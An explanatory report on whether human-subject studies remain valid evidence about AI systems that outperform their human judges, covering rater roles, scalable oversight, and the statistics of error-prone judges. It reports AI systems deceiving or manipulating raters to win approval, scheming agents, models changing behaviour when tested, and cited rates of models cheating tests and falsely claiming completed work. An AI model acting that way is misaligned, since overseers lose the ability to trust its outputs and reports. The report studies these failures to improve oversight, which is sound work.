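# Whether studies with human participants still count as evidence once AI surpasses human judgment

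## What people do in studies of AI systems

A human-subject study collects data directly from people, through an experiment, survey, interview or field trial. In research on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI), some of these studies ask people which of two chatbot answers is better. Others test whether a reviewer can find the mistake in code that a model wrote, or whether people who use an AI system for months become less able to manage without it. According to *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), trials that measure how access to AI changes people's performance increasingly inform decisions about releasing and regulating AI systems.

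According to one argument, once AI systems judge better than the people taking part in a study, nothing those people say or do can establish that a system is accurate or safe. How widely this argument applies depends on what the participants are there to do, which varies a good deal between studies.

### Basic terms

US law uses the term "human subject" more narrowly. Under the Common Rule, the federal policy that protects research participants, a human subject is a living individual "about whom" an investigator obtains information, according to the Department of Health and Human Services' *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018). This definition is hard to apply in AI research because many participants supply information about something other than themselves. A worker who labels the parts of speech in a sentence, for example, tells the researcher about the sentence. *Resolving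 the Human Subjects Status of Machine Learning's Crowdworkers* (2022) argues that, on a strict reading, such a worker is extra labour for the research team and not a human subject. *Beyond Fair Pay* (2021) finds the distinction less clear, since the same task may count as research on human subjects if its goal is to learn how people interpret language.

The wider sense of "participant", meaning anyone from whom researchers collect data directly, is more useful for questions of evidence. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) also starts from direct data collection, but adds that the purpose must be to study how AI systems affect individuals and society. That condition would exclude some of the studies that matter most here, such as those in which people grade a model's answers.

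Researchers score verdicts against ground truth, meaning correct answers they obtained independently of the participants. For a multiple-choice exam this is the answer key, and for a diagnosis it might be the result of a later biopsy. Without ground truth, a researcher can record that two reviewers disagree but cannot tell which is right.

A system is superhuman on a task if it is more accurate on that task than the best available human experts, regardless of its ability on other tasks. Everyday usage is looser. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues observe in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) that machine-learning researchers conventionally consider a problem solved when the best system working alone surpasses "a human baseline". Whether a problem counts as solved therefore depends heavily on which humans supplied the baseline. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests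 of chemical and biological capabilities, likewise notes that outsiders can hardly interpret a comparison with "experts" unless they know what kind of expert the developer recruited.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) describes a company preprint in which an AI system reached 80 to 85.5% accuracy on 304 published diagnostic cases, while 21 physicians averaged 20%. But the cases were extreme, the physicians were generalists, and the experimenters had barred them from using search engines or asking colleagues. The system clearly beat those physicians under those conditions. To be superhuman in the sense above, it would have to beat the best specialists with their usual resources, which the study did not test. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems choose and interpret experiments, has a stricter human baseline. Its developers recruited 24 people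 with research experience directly related to the tasks and paid each of them for 4 to 16 hours of background reading. At least two people attempted each task, and the best attempt became the score to beat.

The claim that AI surpasses human judgment has to name a task before anyone can check it, because ability at one task is a poor guide to ability at another. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions from late 2023, specialists scored 65% and the best model 39%; frontier models passed the specialists within roughly a year, as Margondai and colleagues report. The same review cites a 2026 estimate that robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks. Even within one kind of work, the result can depend on the time allowed. In figures on AI research engineering that Stanford's AI Index published in 2025, the best AI agents scored about four times as high as human experts when both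 had two hours, but half as high when both had 32 hours. Margondai and colleagues add that the human lead has been shrinking on one benchmark after another, so these figures will date quickly.

Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let people supervise systems that outperform them, usually with help from AI. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) is concerned with systems that may be better than people at most of the skills a given task requires. An older usage, which *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) traces to a 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues, concerns how to train a model well when people can check only a little of what it does. In that situation, a person may be perfectly able to judge each answer but have too many to read, so the verdicts are sound even though they cover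 few of the answers. The newer usage raises the question of whether the verdicts themselves are sound. *Comprehension Audits* also notes that there is no documented case of a leading AI company using such methods in production, so experiments are the main public source of evidence about them.

People's judgments already shape the models in use. The best-known case is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices by giving the preferred answer a higher score, and adjust the chatbot until its answers score well. Much of the method's appeal is that nobody needs to write down what a good answer is, but whatever the raters consistently get wrong can pass into the reward model and from there into the chatbot. Bo and colleagues remark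 that RLHF treats the person as a training signal rather than a research subject.

### Evaluators, overseers and people affected

Participants can do different things in studies of AI systems. Suppose a hospital wants to introduce a chatbot that answers patients' questions about their medicines, and runs three studies first.

In one study, 200 patients read the chatbot's answers and rate their accuracy from 1 to 5. The average rating is 4.4, and the hospital concludes that the answers are accurate. The patients are acting as evaluators, because the hospital treats their ratings as the measurement of accuracy and has nothing to check them against. If patients cannot distinguish a sound answer about drug interactions from a fluent wrong one, their ratings measure something other than accuracy, perhaps how reassuring the answers sound.

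The hospital also asks nurses to read 100 answers and flag the ones that contain an error. A panel of specialists has already checked the same answers and found errors in 20. The nurses flag 14 of those 20, along with 8 of the 80 correct answers, so they catch 70% of the errors and raise a false alarm on 10% of the correct answers. This study tests the nurses as overseers. If the chatbot fools a nurse, the study is still sound, because the hospital is measuring how often nurses make such mistakes. But the results would be unreliable if the specialists were wrong. Participants have the same role in sandwiching, a design in which non-experts oversee a model that knows more than they do and experts or an answer key score the result.

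Finally, the hospital randomly assigns patients to the chatbot or a printed leaflet, and three months later it checks pharmacy records to see who is still collecting the medicine as prescribed. These patients are people affected. The hospital measures what they do and doesn't ask them whether the chatbot was right, so they need no medical knowledge to provide good data. Randomized trials of AI's effects on beliefs, health or skills have the same structure.

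This report uses these three roles to organize the material. The literature has no agreed classification of this kind, and existing distinctions divide the studies differently. Bo and colleagues, for instance, group scalable oversight experiments with red-teaming, in which people attack a system to expose its faults, because both treat participants as parts of an evaluation pipeline. That grouping is too coarse for this report, because experiments that score participants against known answers differ greatly from those that have to rely on what participants say.

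A person's role also depends on how researchers use the data, so the same person can change roles without doing anything differently. If the hospital asks its 200 patients how satisfied they are instead of how accurate the answers are, they become people affected, since satisfaction is a fact about the patients and they are the authority on it. The satisfaction score becomes a problem when someone reports it as evidence of accuracy. If the hospital has no specialists and treats the nurses' flags as the official list of errors, the nurses become evaluators. The Common Rule's phrase "about whom" marks nearly the same boundary, although it was written to protect participants and not to sort evidence.

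The nurses' test covers a small part of the overseer's role. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) defines human oversight of an AI system as deliberate human activity that aims to "sufficiently" mitigate the risks of using the system for a specific task. Oversight includes monitoring the system over time and taking over when it fails, and it depends on the overseer's motivation as well as her knowledge. A nurse who catches 70% of errors in a quiet room, knowing that there are errors to find, may well catch fewer on a busy ward after months in which the chatbot was almost always right.

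### A disputed kind of evidence

Researchers disagree about how much studies with people are worth, mostly for reasons that have little to do with superhuman AI. Kulveit and colleagues want more of them, and argue that the field should evaluate people and AI systems working together. They would reserve studies with real participants for systems close to deployment, where they consider such studies necessary for full validity. They concede that these studies are slower and more expensive than running a model on a fixed dataset, and that differences in people's skill and motivation make the results noisy and hard to reproduce. They think simulated users might speed up early screening but probably underrepresent the biases and fatigue of real users.

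Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 practitioners with experience of trials of this kind, who pointed out that AI systems change quickly, sometimes during a study, as do users' skills and the tools available to the comparison group. A sound trial may therefore describe conditions that no longer hold. Evidence can lose value in this way as AI advances, but the same problem would arise with any fast-changing technology, even one that never surpassed human judgment.

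Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 people working on AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. The survey described four risks: the erosion of programming skills; biased decisions in courts, hospitals and hiring; the decline of less widely used languages; and human extinction through AI systems with misaligned goals. For each risk, respondents rated the usefulness of several methods on a five-point scale. Some methods involved people, such as testing an intervention with users, and others did not, such as building an automated benchmark. The outcome of interest was the rating for human methods minus the rating for non-human methods.

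To explain that gap, Bo and colleagues fitted a mixed-effects model, a regression that gives each respondent a personal baseline. Apart from the personal baselines, the estimates amount to:

gap = 0.74 − 0.33 (if the risk lies in the future) − 0.38 (if the risk is low) − 0.32 (if the respondent is a technical researcher) − 0.24 (if the respondent works on governance)

Sociotechnical researchers, a group that includes psychologists and specialists in human–computer interaction, clearly preferred human methods when they considered a current, high risk (starting value 0.74). The preference was weaker for future scenarios (−0.33) and among technical researchers (−0.32), while the governance coefficient was not statistically significant. Adding 0.74, −0.33 and −0.32 gives a predicted gap of 0.09, or practically no preference, for a technical researcher who considers a high future risk.

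Respondents in every discipline rated the value of research with people above the amount they currently did. They said that lack of time and funding had held them back more than doubts about whether such studies are useful or robust. On a scale from 0 to 4, time averaged 2.6, funding 2.3 and doubts 1.2. Interviewees also complained about badly controlled trials, vague measures of notions such as trust, and models that developers update too often for studies with people to keep up. These complaints are about how researchers run the studies, not about participants becoming too weak as judges.

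The sample has clear limits. Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through their own professional networks and among attendees of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI's conference. More than 90% of respondents worked in North America or Europe and about 71% in academia. Only seven came from industry, where much of the relevant work takes place. The interviewees had volunteered for a follow-up and were probably well disposed to research with human participants, so the strongest sceptics may be missing. Bo and colleagues disclose that they have all done empirical work with people.

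The coefficient for future scenarios is the result most likely to be misused, because it looks like expert support for the view that human studies will lose their value as AI improves. It is based on only two scenarios, the decline of languages and human extinction, which differ from the current scenarios in much more than when they are set. For extinction, the human methods offered were work with expert red-teamers and interviews with teams that had deployed powerful systems. Neither method scores overseers against known answers or measures how an AI system affects its users. The other scenarios did include studies of users, such as an evaluation of how people respond to a feature that answers in their local language. But none of the questions was about whether studies with people would still be informative if an AI system judged better than the participants. The survey measured researchers'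 attitudes to methods and did not test the argument that superhuman AI makes human-subject studies worthless as evidence.

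## The argument that people cannot validate a system that judges better than they do

Several texts contain parts of the argument against human-subject studies, and most of them are about training AI systems, not about studying people. In its strongest form, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A study that uses human verdicts is evidence about a system only so far as the verdicts track the truth.
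2. Verdicts track the truth less closely as tasks exceed the judges' competence.
3. A system that developers train for approval comes to make the errors that its judges miss.
4. Beyond the level of the best experts, nothing independent of the verdicts reveals that they have failed.
5. Therefore, favourable human verdicts stop supporting claims that the system is accurate or safe.

Verdicts track the truth if people approve of correct answers more often than incorrect ones. The patients' average rating of 4.4 for the hospital's chatbot is informative only if their verdicts meet this condition. Premise 1 is just this requirement, which is hard to dispute.

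Premise 2 is about people's ability to judge work, which can exceed their ability to do it. Someone who cannot solve a sudoku can still check a completed one, so a system could be superhuman at a task while ordinary people remained good judges of its work. The premise matters when checking the work is also hard. A patient who reads that two drugs are safe to take together cannot tell from the answer whether it is true, because a false answer would look the same. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) adds that people may have to judge material that is unfamiliar as well as complex, which would further weaken their supervision.

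Premise 3 is that training can concentrate a system's errors where human judges miss them, which goes beyond ordinary human error. Suppose the developer trains the chatbot on the patients' ratings. Patients notice rude or confusing answers, so training removes those. They don't notice wrong doses, so training doesn't correct them and rewards whatever makes the answers containing them look trustworthy. The average rating might rise to 4.8 with no gain in accuracy. If human approval wasn't used in training, there is less reason to expect the system's errors to be concentrated where judges miss them.

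On premise 4, the hospital can currently find the wrong doses by asking its specialists. If the chatbot became more accurate than any specialist, a disagreement between them would no longer show which was wrong. The premise does not hold for some tasks, such as chess, where a program wins or loses whatever the spectators think, and formal proofs, which a computer can check. The argument is strongest for tasks that have no such check and whose consequences appear late or never.

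### From costly judges to incompetent ones

The early literature treated human judgment as sound but time-consuming to obtain. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) imagined a robot that cleans offices. Its real objective might be how happy the user would be after spending a few hours inspecting the result, but nobody has time for that after every training run, so developers use signals that are easier to measure, such as visible dirt. One remedy they proposed was to show the robot its true reward on a small fraction of runs and have it learn to predict the reward on the rest. This scheme treats the careful human verdict as the truth, which is incompatible with premise 2.

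The same paper contains an early form of premise 3. A robot that earns reward for seeing no mess might close its eyes, and one that earns reward for using cleaning supplies might pour bleach down the drain. Amodei and colleagues connect these cases to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target. They expected thorough oversight to reveal at least some of these tricks.

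*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) considers tasks that people cannot judge, however much effort they make. A program can score a game and a person can label an image, but no single person can set economic policy well or take in enough information to judge how well an AI system is setting it. The paper describes such tasks as "beyond human scale", which amounts to premise 2. It also gives an example of premise 3, in which users' reported satisfaction may be a good proxy for long-term benefit to society until a system maximizes it by keeping up false appearances or manipulating users into giving high ratings.

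The argument allows for one exception to premise 4. People might eventually judge an economic policy from several years of growth figures, although such feedback is too slow to be much use in training. The delay matters less to a researcher who only wants to know whether the policy worked.

*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) argues that people will at some point be unable to tell whether an artificial general intelligence (AGI) is serving their interests or deceiving them, so overseeing it is no longer a matter of data efficiency or human effort.

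Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *AGI Ruin* (2022) gives the bleakest version of this argument. He argues that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors", so a system that learns perfectly from their feedback learns the errors too, because predicting ratings accurately includes predicting the mistaken ones. A high rating also doesn't establish that an action was good, since a system can get high ratings by deceiving or replacing the raters. In his view, people cannot foresee the consequences of a much smarter system's output by inspecting it, and a system that understands its situation can choose its visible output to mislead them. He also expects some dangerous behaviour to appear only in systems too dangerous to experiment on, so developers must succeed on the "first critical try".

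*AGI Ruin* claims that raters' errors are systematic, which is its contribution to the argument about human studies. Much of the text concerns what an AI system would want, which the argument does not need. It is also about systems that could kill everyone, a far stronger assumption than superhuman accuracy on one task.

A later dialogue, *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, separates two problems. In the first, training repeatedly selects outputs that look good to the rater, so accidental misrepresentation grows into sophisticated deception. The second exists even before this selection, because people's ratings can be far from what they want. One speaker describes a visitor to a theme park who spends 95% of the day in queues, which then make up perhaps 30% of her memory of it. Her rating afterwards would be sincere but would still misrepresent the day. One speaker points out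 that training on ratings also reinforces a lot of behaviour that really is good. The other replies that ratings can safely be slightly wrong everywhere, but not wildly wrong in some situations. Premise 3 depends on ratings being wildly wrong in situations that training will find.

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, drew a practical conclusion about research methods. Their example is a superhuman assistant that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code, which people could not reliably check for safety or for fidelity to the user's intentions. They object that earlier experiments on people supervising current models, including the work of Bowman and colleagues, did not address the core difficulties that superhuman models may bring. Their own experiments replaced the human supervisor with a small language model and had it label examples for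 a larger one. They measured the share of the gap that the larger model recovered:

performance gap recovered = (score with weak labels − weak supervisor's score) ÷ (score with correct labels − weak supervisor's score)

If the supervisor scores 60%, the larger model scores 70% after training on its labels, and the same model would score 80% after training on correct labels, then the larger model has recovered half of the 20-point gap. On language tasks, a GPT-4 model with a supervisor at about the level of GPT-2 typically recovered about half of the gap, and nearly 80% with a training term that encouraged confident predictions. Recovery was particularly poor on predicting which chatbot answers people prefer.

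Burns and colleagues see an advantage in needing no human participants, since experiments run faster without them. But the formula requires correct labels, and they acknowledge in a footnote that nobody will have these for tasks that superhuman models solve and people cannot evaluate. They also warn that weak models' errors may differ from the errors people will make. Replacing participants with weak models therefore does not refute premise 4, and it raises the further question of whether those models resemble people in the relevant way.

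*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) applies the same premise to governance theory, arguing that oversight requires an overseer who can independently evaluate the system. Rost rated six arrangements, from risk scores in criminal sentencing to AI companies' voluntary commitments, and found that disclosure helps less where the capability gap between overseer and system is larger. A sentencing tool is opaque because its method is a trade secret, which a court could order released. Disclosure is less help with a model that detects that it is being tested and changes its behaviour. However, the arrangements with the largest gap also tend to have the weakest institutions, which could also explain the result. Rost, who did all the ratings himself, says that his sample cannot separate the two explanations.

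### When AI does the safety research

Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the aims that people intend. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, examines a plan to hand more and more of this research to AI agents. Under this plan, each agent helps people gather evidence about whether its successor is safe to deploy, and this continues until the agents far surpass people.

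Each round produces an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next agent is not scheming, meaning strategically pursuing a hidden objective. The estimate has to be calibrated, so if assessors give many agents a 1% risk of scheming, about 1% of those agents should be scheming. Bowkis and colleagues argue that the assessment could be catastrophically wrong even if the agents doing the research are not sabotaging it.

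The problem arises with what the paper calls hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks. A fuzzy task lacks the clear criteria for success that a crisp task, such as proving a mathematical result, has. People may still judge a fuzzy task well, as when they say whether a picture contains a bus, but it becomes hard to supervise when their judgment about it is systematically flawed. The paper's historical example is the luminiferous aether, a supposed medium for light waves that physicists widely accepted in the 19th century without supporting evidence. That mistake involved no superhuman system, so people can fail as judges well before AI surpasses them.

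A safety assessment requires at least two such judgments. Researchers cannot safely test a powerful agent by giving it the chance to cause serious harm, so they have to study proxies, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and then judge what the results imply about the agent itself.

Reviewers also have to combine findings that may share a flaw. If ten papers each have a 30% chance of missing a scheming agent, and the misses are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is 0.3¹⁰, or about six in a million. But if all ten rely on the same theory of how agents behave, and there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong in a way that makes them all fail, the chance that all ten miss the agent is at least 10%. These numbers are only illustrative, but someone could review each paper competently and still reach a badly overconfident conclusion by treating the misses as independent.

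Bowkis and colleagues expect errors in AI-generated research to be harder to find than errors in human research. Applying premise 3 to science, training for human approval concentrates errors where reviewers are least likely to look. Agents may also make mistakes that no human colleague would, such as giving a test file a name that reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. Agents with the same weights and training data will tend to make the same mistakes. Reviewers will face more work than they can read carefully, and some arguments may be impossible for people to follow.

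The evidence for this part is indirect. The paper cites developers' own reports that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests in 45% of attempts at impossible coding tasks, and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed such tasks in 29% of samples. These figures are evidence that current models produce misleading work, but not that reviewers miss it, and Bowkis and colleagues say that many such errors are still relatively easy to catch. The paper argues about what could happen and does not measure how often human reviewers fail.

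Scientists can usually recover from poor judgment because later results expose it. Experiments eventually led physicists to abandon the aether, although this process works less well in fields such as psychology, where hypotheses are harder to verify. Alignment lacks *safe* feedback loops like these. If an assessment is too optimistic, the first clear sign may be the behaviour of a misaligned agent that its developer has already deployed. A more careful version of premise 4 is therefore that the failure may well be discovered, but only after it has done irreparable harm. This version covers fewer cases, because a hospital that finds wrong doses in its records, for example, can usually withdraw the chatbot and correct the problem.

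### Three conclusions of different strength

People who accept some or all of these premises may mean quite different things when they say that human studies lose their value.

The strongest claim is that such studies provide no evidence. This would be true only if a bad system were as likely as a good one to get a favourable verdict. Premise 2 implies only that the connection between verdict and truth weakens, not that it disappears. It would nearly disappear if a system could reliably deceive its judges, which is the case *AGI Ruin* discusses.

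Premises 1 and 2 on their own support a much milder claim, that studies with human participants provide less evidence per participant. If judges make more mistakes but make them independently, researchers can compensate by recruiting more judges. Under premise 3, this doesn't work, because extra judges who share a blind spot will all approve of the same wrong answer.

The remaining claim is that human verdicts provide evidence only with an added assumption. The nurses who caught 70% of the chatbot's errors were checking answers that specialists could also check. To apply that figure to answers beyond the specialists' knowledge, the hospital must assume that errors there are no harder to notice. Bowkis and colleagues describe the same difficulty in training, where developers can train an agent on tasks people can supervise but cannot directly measure whether the skill carries over to tasks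 nobody can evaluate.

Together, the four premises best support this conditional claim. Much of ordinary science also depends on such assumptions, as when doctors apply a drug trial's results to patients who were not in it. But doctors can follow those patients and find out whether the assumption held. According to premise 4, nobody could do the same for a superhuman system, or at least not in time.

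### What the replies deny

Each of the main replies rejects a particular step.

| Reply | Premise denied | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| Checking is easier than doing | 2 | People can recognize good work that they could not have produced. |
| AI assistance for judges | 2 | With help, people can judge tasks that they could not judge alone. |
| Weak-to-strong generalization | 3 | A capable model can learn what its supervisors were aiming at without copying their mistakes. |
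| Tests with known answers | 4 | Researchers can measure how judges fail on tasks where experts or later results supply the truth. |
| Automatic checks and real outcomes | 4 | Proof checkers, working code or long-term results can expose errors without relying on anyone's verdict. |
| Successive AI checkers | 4 | A trusted system can check one that is only slightly more capable. |

AI assistance takes several forms. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a less informed judge picks the winner. Christiano and colleagues proposed iterated amplification, in which a person breaks a hard question into easier ones, copies of the current model answer those, and the person combines the results. The model then learns to reproduce the combined answer, and the cycle repeats with a slightly better model. They tested it on five algorithmic puzzles with a hand-written program in place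 of the person, so, as they point out, the results cannot show whether people can break down interesting real-world tasks.

Another reply accepts all four premises but limits their scope. The argument applies to studies that use participants' verdicts to measure the system. It does not apply in the same way to studies that test how well people oversee a system, because the participants' mistakes are among the results. Premise 4 still affects these studies, since there may be no answer key for tasks beyond expert level, and researchers would then have to use substitute tasks.

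Bowkis and colleagues recommend studies of this kind, using either tasks that experts can judge and non-experts cannot, or finished research problems whose results appeared after the model's training data ended. In one proposed experiment, non-experts would work on such problems with AI agents while researchers varied the team structure and review method and recorded how often the teams reached the correct result.

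The argument does not apply to studies of how a system affects people. Even if a hospital's chatbot knew more than every doctor there and influenced patients in ways they never noticed, pharmacy records would still show whether those patients collected their medicine.

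## How a human verdict stops carrying information

When people evaluate answers, the result is often a single number, the share they approved. How closely that share follows accuracy depends on how often they approve right answers and how often they approve wrong ones, and simple algebra gives the exact relationship.

### From accuracy to approval

Three quantities determine the approval rate:

- *a* is the system's true accuracy, the share of its answers that are correct
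- *s* is the chance that a judge approves a correct answer
- *t* is the chance that a judge rejects a wrong answer

Judges approve a fraction *s* of the correct answers, which make up a share *a* of the total. They also let through a fraction 1 − *t* of the wrong ones, which make up the remaining 1 − *a*. The approval rate *p* is therefore:

p = s·a + (1 − t)(1 − a)

The hospital's nurses approved 72 of the 80 correct answers (s = 0.9) and rejected 14 of the 20 wrong ones (t = 0.7). Their approval rate was 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.78, close to the chatbot's true accuracy of 0.8. The two figures are close only because the 8 correct answers the nurses rejected were nearly offset by the 6 wrong ones they approved.

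Someone who knows *s* and *t* can solve the equation for accuracy:

a = (p + t − 1) ÷ (s + t − 1)

For the nurses this gives 0.48 ÷ 0.6 = 0.8, the right figure. The formula comes from epidemiology. *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (Rogan and Gladen, 1978) showed that when a test makes mistakes, the share of positive results is a bad estimate of how common the disease is. There, *a* is the share of people with the disease, *s* is the test's sensitivity and *t* its specificity. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies the same correction to language models that grade other models' answers, a common and cheap substitute for human raters. The algebra is the same whether the judge is a person or a machine, so some recent work on AI judges also applies to human ones.

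### Telling two models apart

Rearranging the first equation gives p = (1 − t) + (s + t − 1)·a, so each extra point of accuracy adds s + t − 1 points of approval. This factor is 1 for perfect judges and 0 for judges who approve right and wrong answers equally often.

Suppose a developer wants to test whether a model with 95% accuracy is better than one with 90%, using judges who approve 95% of correct answers (s = 0.95). The last column below gives the number of answers the developer needs from each model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level.

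| Chance of rejecting a wrong answer (t) | Approval of the 90% model | Approval of the 95% model | Difference in points | Answers needed per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 88.5% | 91.75% | +3.25 | about 1,300 |
| 0.4 | 91.5% | 93.25% | +1.75 | about 3,600 |
| 0.1 | 94.5% | 94.75% | +0.25 | about 128,000 |
| 0.05 | 95% | 95% | 0 | no number is enough |
| 0 | 95.5% | 95.25% | −0.25 | more data favour the worse model |

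Perfect judges would need about 430 answers per model. When *t* falls from 0.7 to 0.1, the difference in approval shrinks by a factor of 13. That alone would multiply the required sample by 13², or 169, but approval rates near 100% vary less from sample to sample, so the sample grows by a factor of about 97. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) cites the corresponding result that the correction formula's variance grows in proportion to 1 ÷ (s + t − 1)².

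Approval also rises down the table as judges catch fewer errors. The 90% model's approval rate is 88.5% with judges who catch most errors and 94.5% with judges who catch few. If a hospital's chatbot gained six points in approval, the cause could therefore be a better chatbot or worse judges.

A judge with a high *s* and a low *t* is realistic. *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, from AICET, a centre at the National University of Singapore, reports that 14 language models approved valid feedback over 96% of the time but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. People's error rates may well be different, but anyone who tends to approve whatever looks reasonable will also have a high *s* and a low *t*.

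The comparison reverses when *s* + *t* is below 1, because judges then approve a larger share of the wrong answers than of the correct ones. In the bottom row they approve every wrong answer and 95% of the correct ones, so the better model loses a little approval for each error it avoids. Something similar could happen if patients preferred a confident wrong answer to a correct one that admits uncertainty. A researcher who knew *s* and *t* could still use such verdicts, since the correction works with a negative denominator. Without those values she would choose the worse model, and a larger sample would make her more confident in that choice.

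When s + t = 1, the denominator is zero. Approval then equals *s* whatever the system's accuracy, so the verdicts provide no information about the system, as *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* explains. The strongest claim in the argument, that human verdicts are no evidence at all, is true only in this case.

### When nobody knows the judges' error rates

An approval rate depends on three unknowns: the system's accuracy, the share of correct answers that judges approve, and the share of wrong answers that they reject. Suppose judges approve 94.5% of a system's answers. The system could be 90% accurate, with judges approving 95% of correct answers and rejecting 10% of wrong ones. It could also be 50% accurate, if judges approve 99% of correct answers and still reject 10% of wrong ones. Or it could be 99% accurate, with judges approving 95% of correct answers and rejecting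 55% of wrong ones. Collecting more judgements makes the estimate of the approval rate more precise, but it can't distinguish these cases because the approval rate is the same in all three.

If at least three judges assess each answer, a statistician can in principle work out their error rates from the pattern of agreement alone, provided the judges are all better than chance and make their mistakes independently. But if they share a blind spot, as premise 3 predicts, their agreement on wrong answers looks like accuracy.

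Asking judges to compare two answers, as developers do in RLHF, does not avoid the problem. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, studied judges who favour elaborate answers. In their model, the judge responds to an answer's apparent quality:

apparent quality = true quality + c × elaborateness

where *c* is the strength of the bias. If *c* is lower by some amount and the true quality of every elaborate answer is higher by the same amount, apparent quality doesn't change, and neither does the predicted result of any comparison. The comparisons therefore cannot show whether elaborate answers win because they are better or because the judge likes elaboration. Xu and colleagues confirmed this on 48 sets of verdicts from real AI judges, where collecting 26 times as many comparisons added no information about *c*.

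Statistical software will still estimate *c*, because the usual method assumes that quality and elaborateness are unrelated. The correction helped Xu and colleagues find the best answers when this was roughly true, but it removed genuine quality along with the bias when better answers were more elaborate.

They found two solutions. One is to get trusted labels for a few items and check whether the correction improves agreement with them. With ten or more labels, their check never wrongly recommended the correction in 6,000 decisions, although they put the upper limit on that error rate at 6%. The other is to show judges a terse and an elaborate version of the same content, so that any difference in the verdicts must come from presentation. This works for features that a researcher can change without changing the content. It would not show whether the hospital's patients overlook wrong doses,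 because a wrong dose is part of the content.

For errors of that kind, the hospital needs a calibration set, a sample of answers that specialists have marked as right or wrong. The nurses' test was a small one. They caught 14 of 20 errors, so their true *t* could plausibly be anywhere from 0.46 to 0.88. Suppose they now approve 84% of the answers from a new version of the chatbot. The corrected accuracy is 90% if *t* is 0.7, but it ranges from 83% to 92% across the plausible values of *t*, even if *s* is exactly 0.9 and neither rate has changed.

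Calibration requires more checking as systems improve. At 80% accuracy, specialists find 20 errors by checking 100 answers. At 99% accuracy, they would have to check about 2,000 to find as many, and until they do, nobody has a good estimate of *t*. This problem arises while the specialists can still fully judge the answers, well before any system is superhuman.

A lack of complaints from judges is weak evidence for the same reason. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an AI judge that recognized only about a fifth of the known failure patterns in a company's transaction agents and flagged nothing in one batch of conversations. It concludes that a near-zero flag rate is uninformative about the number of failures. That is right when the judge's detection rate for individual failures is unknown, as it was here. If the company had known that the judge caught 20% of individual failures, the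 absence of flags in a large batch would have been good evidence that failures were rare.

### How many expert labels a weak judge can save

Expert labels cost more than ordinary verdicts, so researchers often have experts label a small sample and use ordinary verdicts for the rest. In prediction-powered inference, a standard method for this, they calculate the approval rate on the large sample, use the small one to measure how far approval differs from accuracy, and subtract the difference. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proved a limit on how many expert labels any such method can save.

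The theorem assumes that each answer is either right or wrong and that each verdict is either approval or rejection. It also assumes that researchers draw both samples at random and use an unbiased estimator, meaning one that gives the right accuracy on average whatever the judge's error rates are. Finally, the judge must agree with the truth at least half the time, but no more often than the system is right:

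0.5 ≤ s·a + t(1 − a) ≤ a

Under these conditions, adding the judge's verdicts helps at most as much as doubling the number of expert labels. A study that would need 1,000 expert labels without the judge still needs at least 500 with it, however many verdicts the judge supplies.

Under the last condition, the theorem applies to any judge whose verdicts are no more accurate than blanket approval (provided the system is right at least half the time), because someone who approves every answer is right exactly as often as the system. As the system improves, the theorem covers more accurate judges. If a chatbot is right 99% of the time, the theorem covers even a judge whose verdicts are right 98% of the time.

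The actual saving depends on ρ, the correlation between verdicts and truth. With unlimited verdicts, the study behaves as if it had 1 ÷ (1 − ρ²) times as many expert labels, and Dorner and colleagues show that ρ² cannot exceed one half under the conditions above. In terms of the error rates:

ρ² = a(1 − a)(s + t − 1)² ÷ p(1 − p)

For the model with 95% accuracy in the table, judges with t = 0.7 reduce the number of expert labels needed from 1,000 to about 735. Judges with t = 0.1 reduce it only to about 998, so their verdicts are practically useless. Yet these judges agree with the truth on about 91% of answers, mostly because the model is usually right and they usually approve its answers. A high agreement rate is therefore poor evidence that a judge is useful. Dorner and colleagues prove that a judge can have any agreement rate below 100% without reducing the number of expert labels needed.

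They also describe a natural way for a ranking to reverse. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly and grades two models by whether their answers match the judge's own. Both models get those 80 right, and of the remaining 20, one gets 5 right and the other 10. The judge marks each of these extra correct answers wrong, so the weaker model scores 95 and the stronger one 90. For a judge and models of this kind, cheap verdicts can add at most the equivalent of 12.5% more expert labels.

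In experiments with AI judges on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the possible saving was often much smaller than half. It exceeded half only when leading models of the time judged a far weaker one. On MT-Bench, which compares chatbots' answers, it sometimes came close to half but never reached it.

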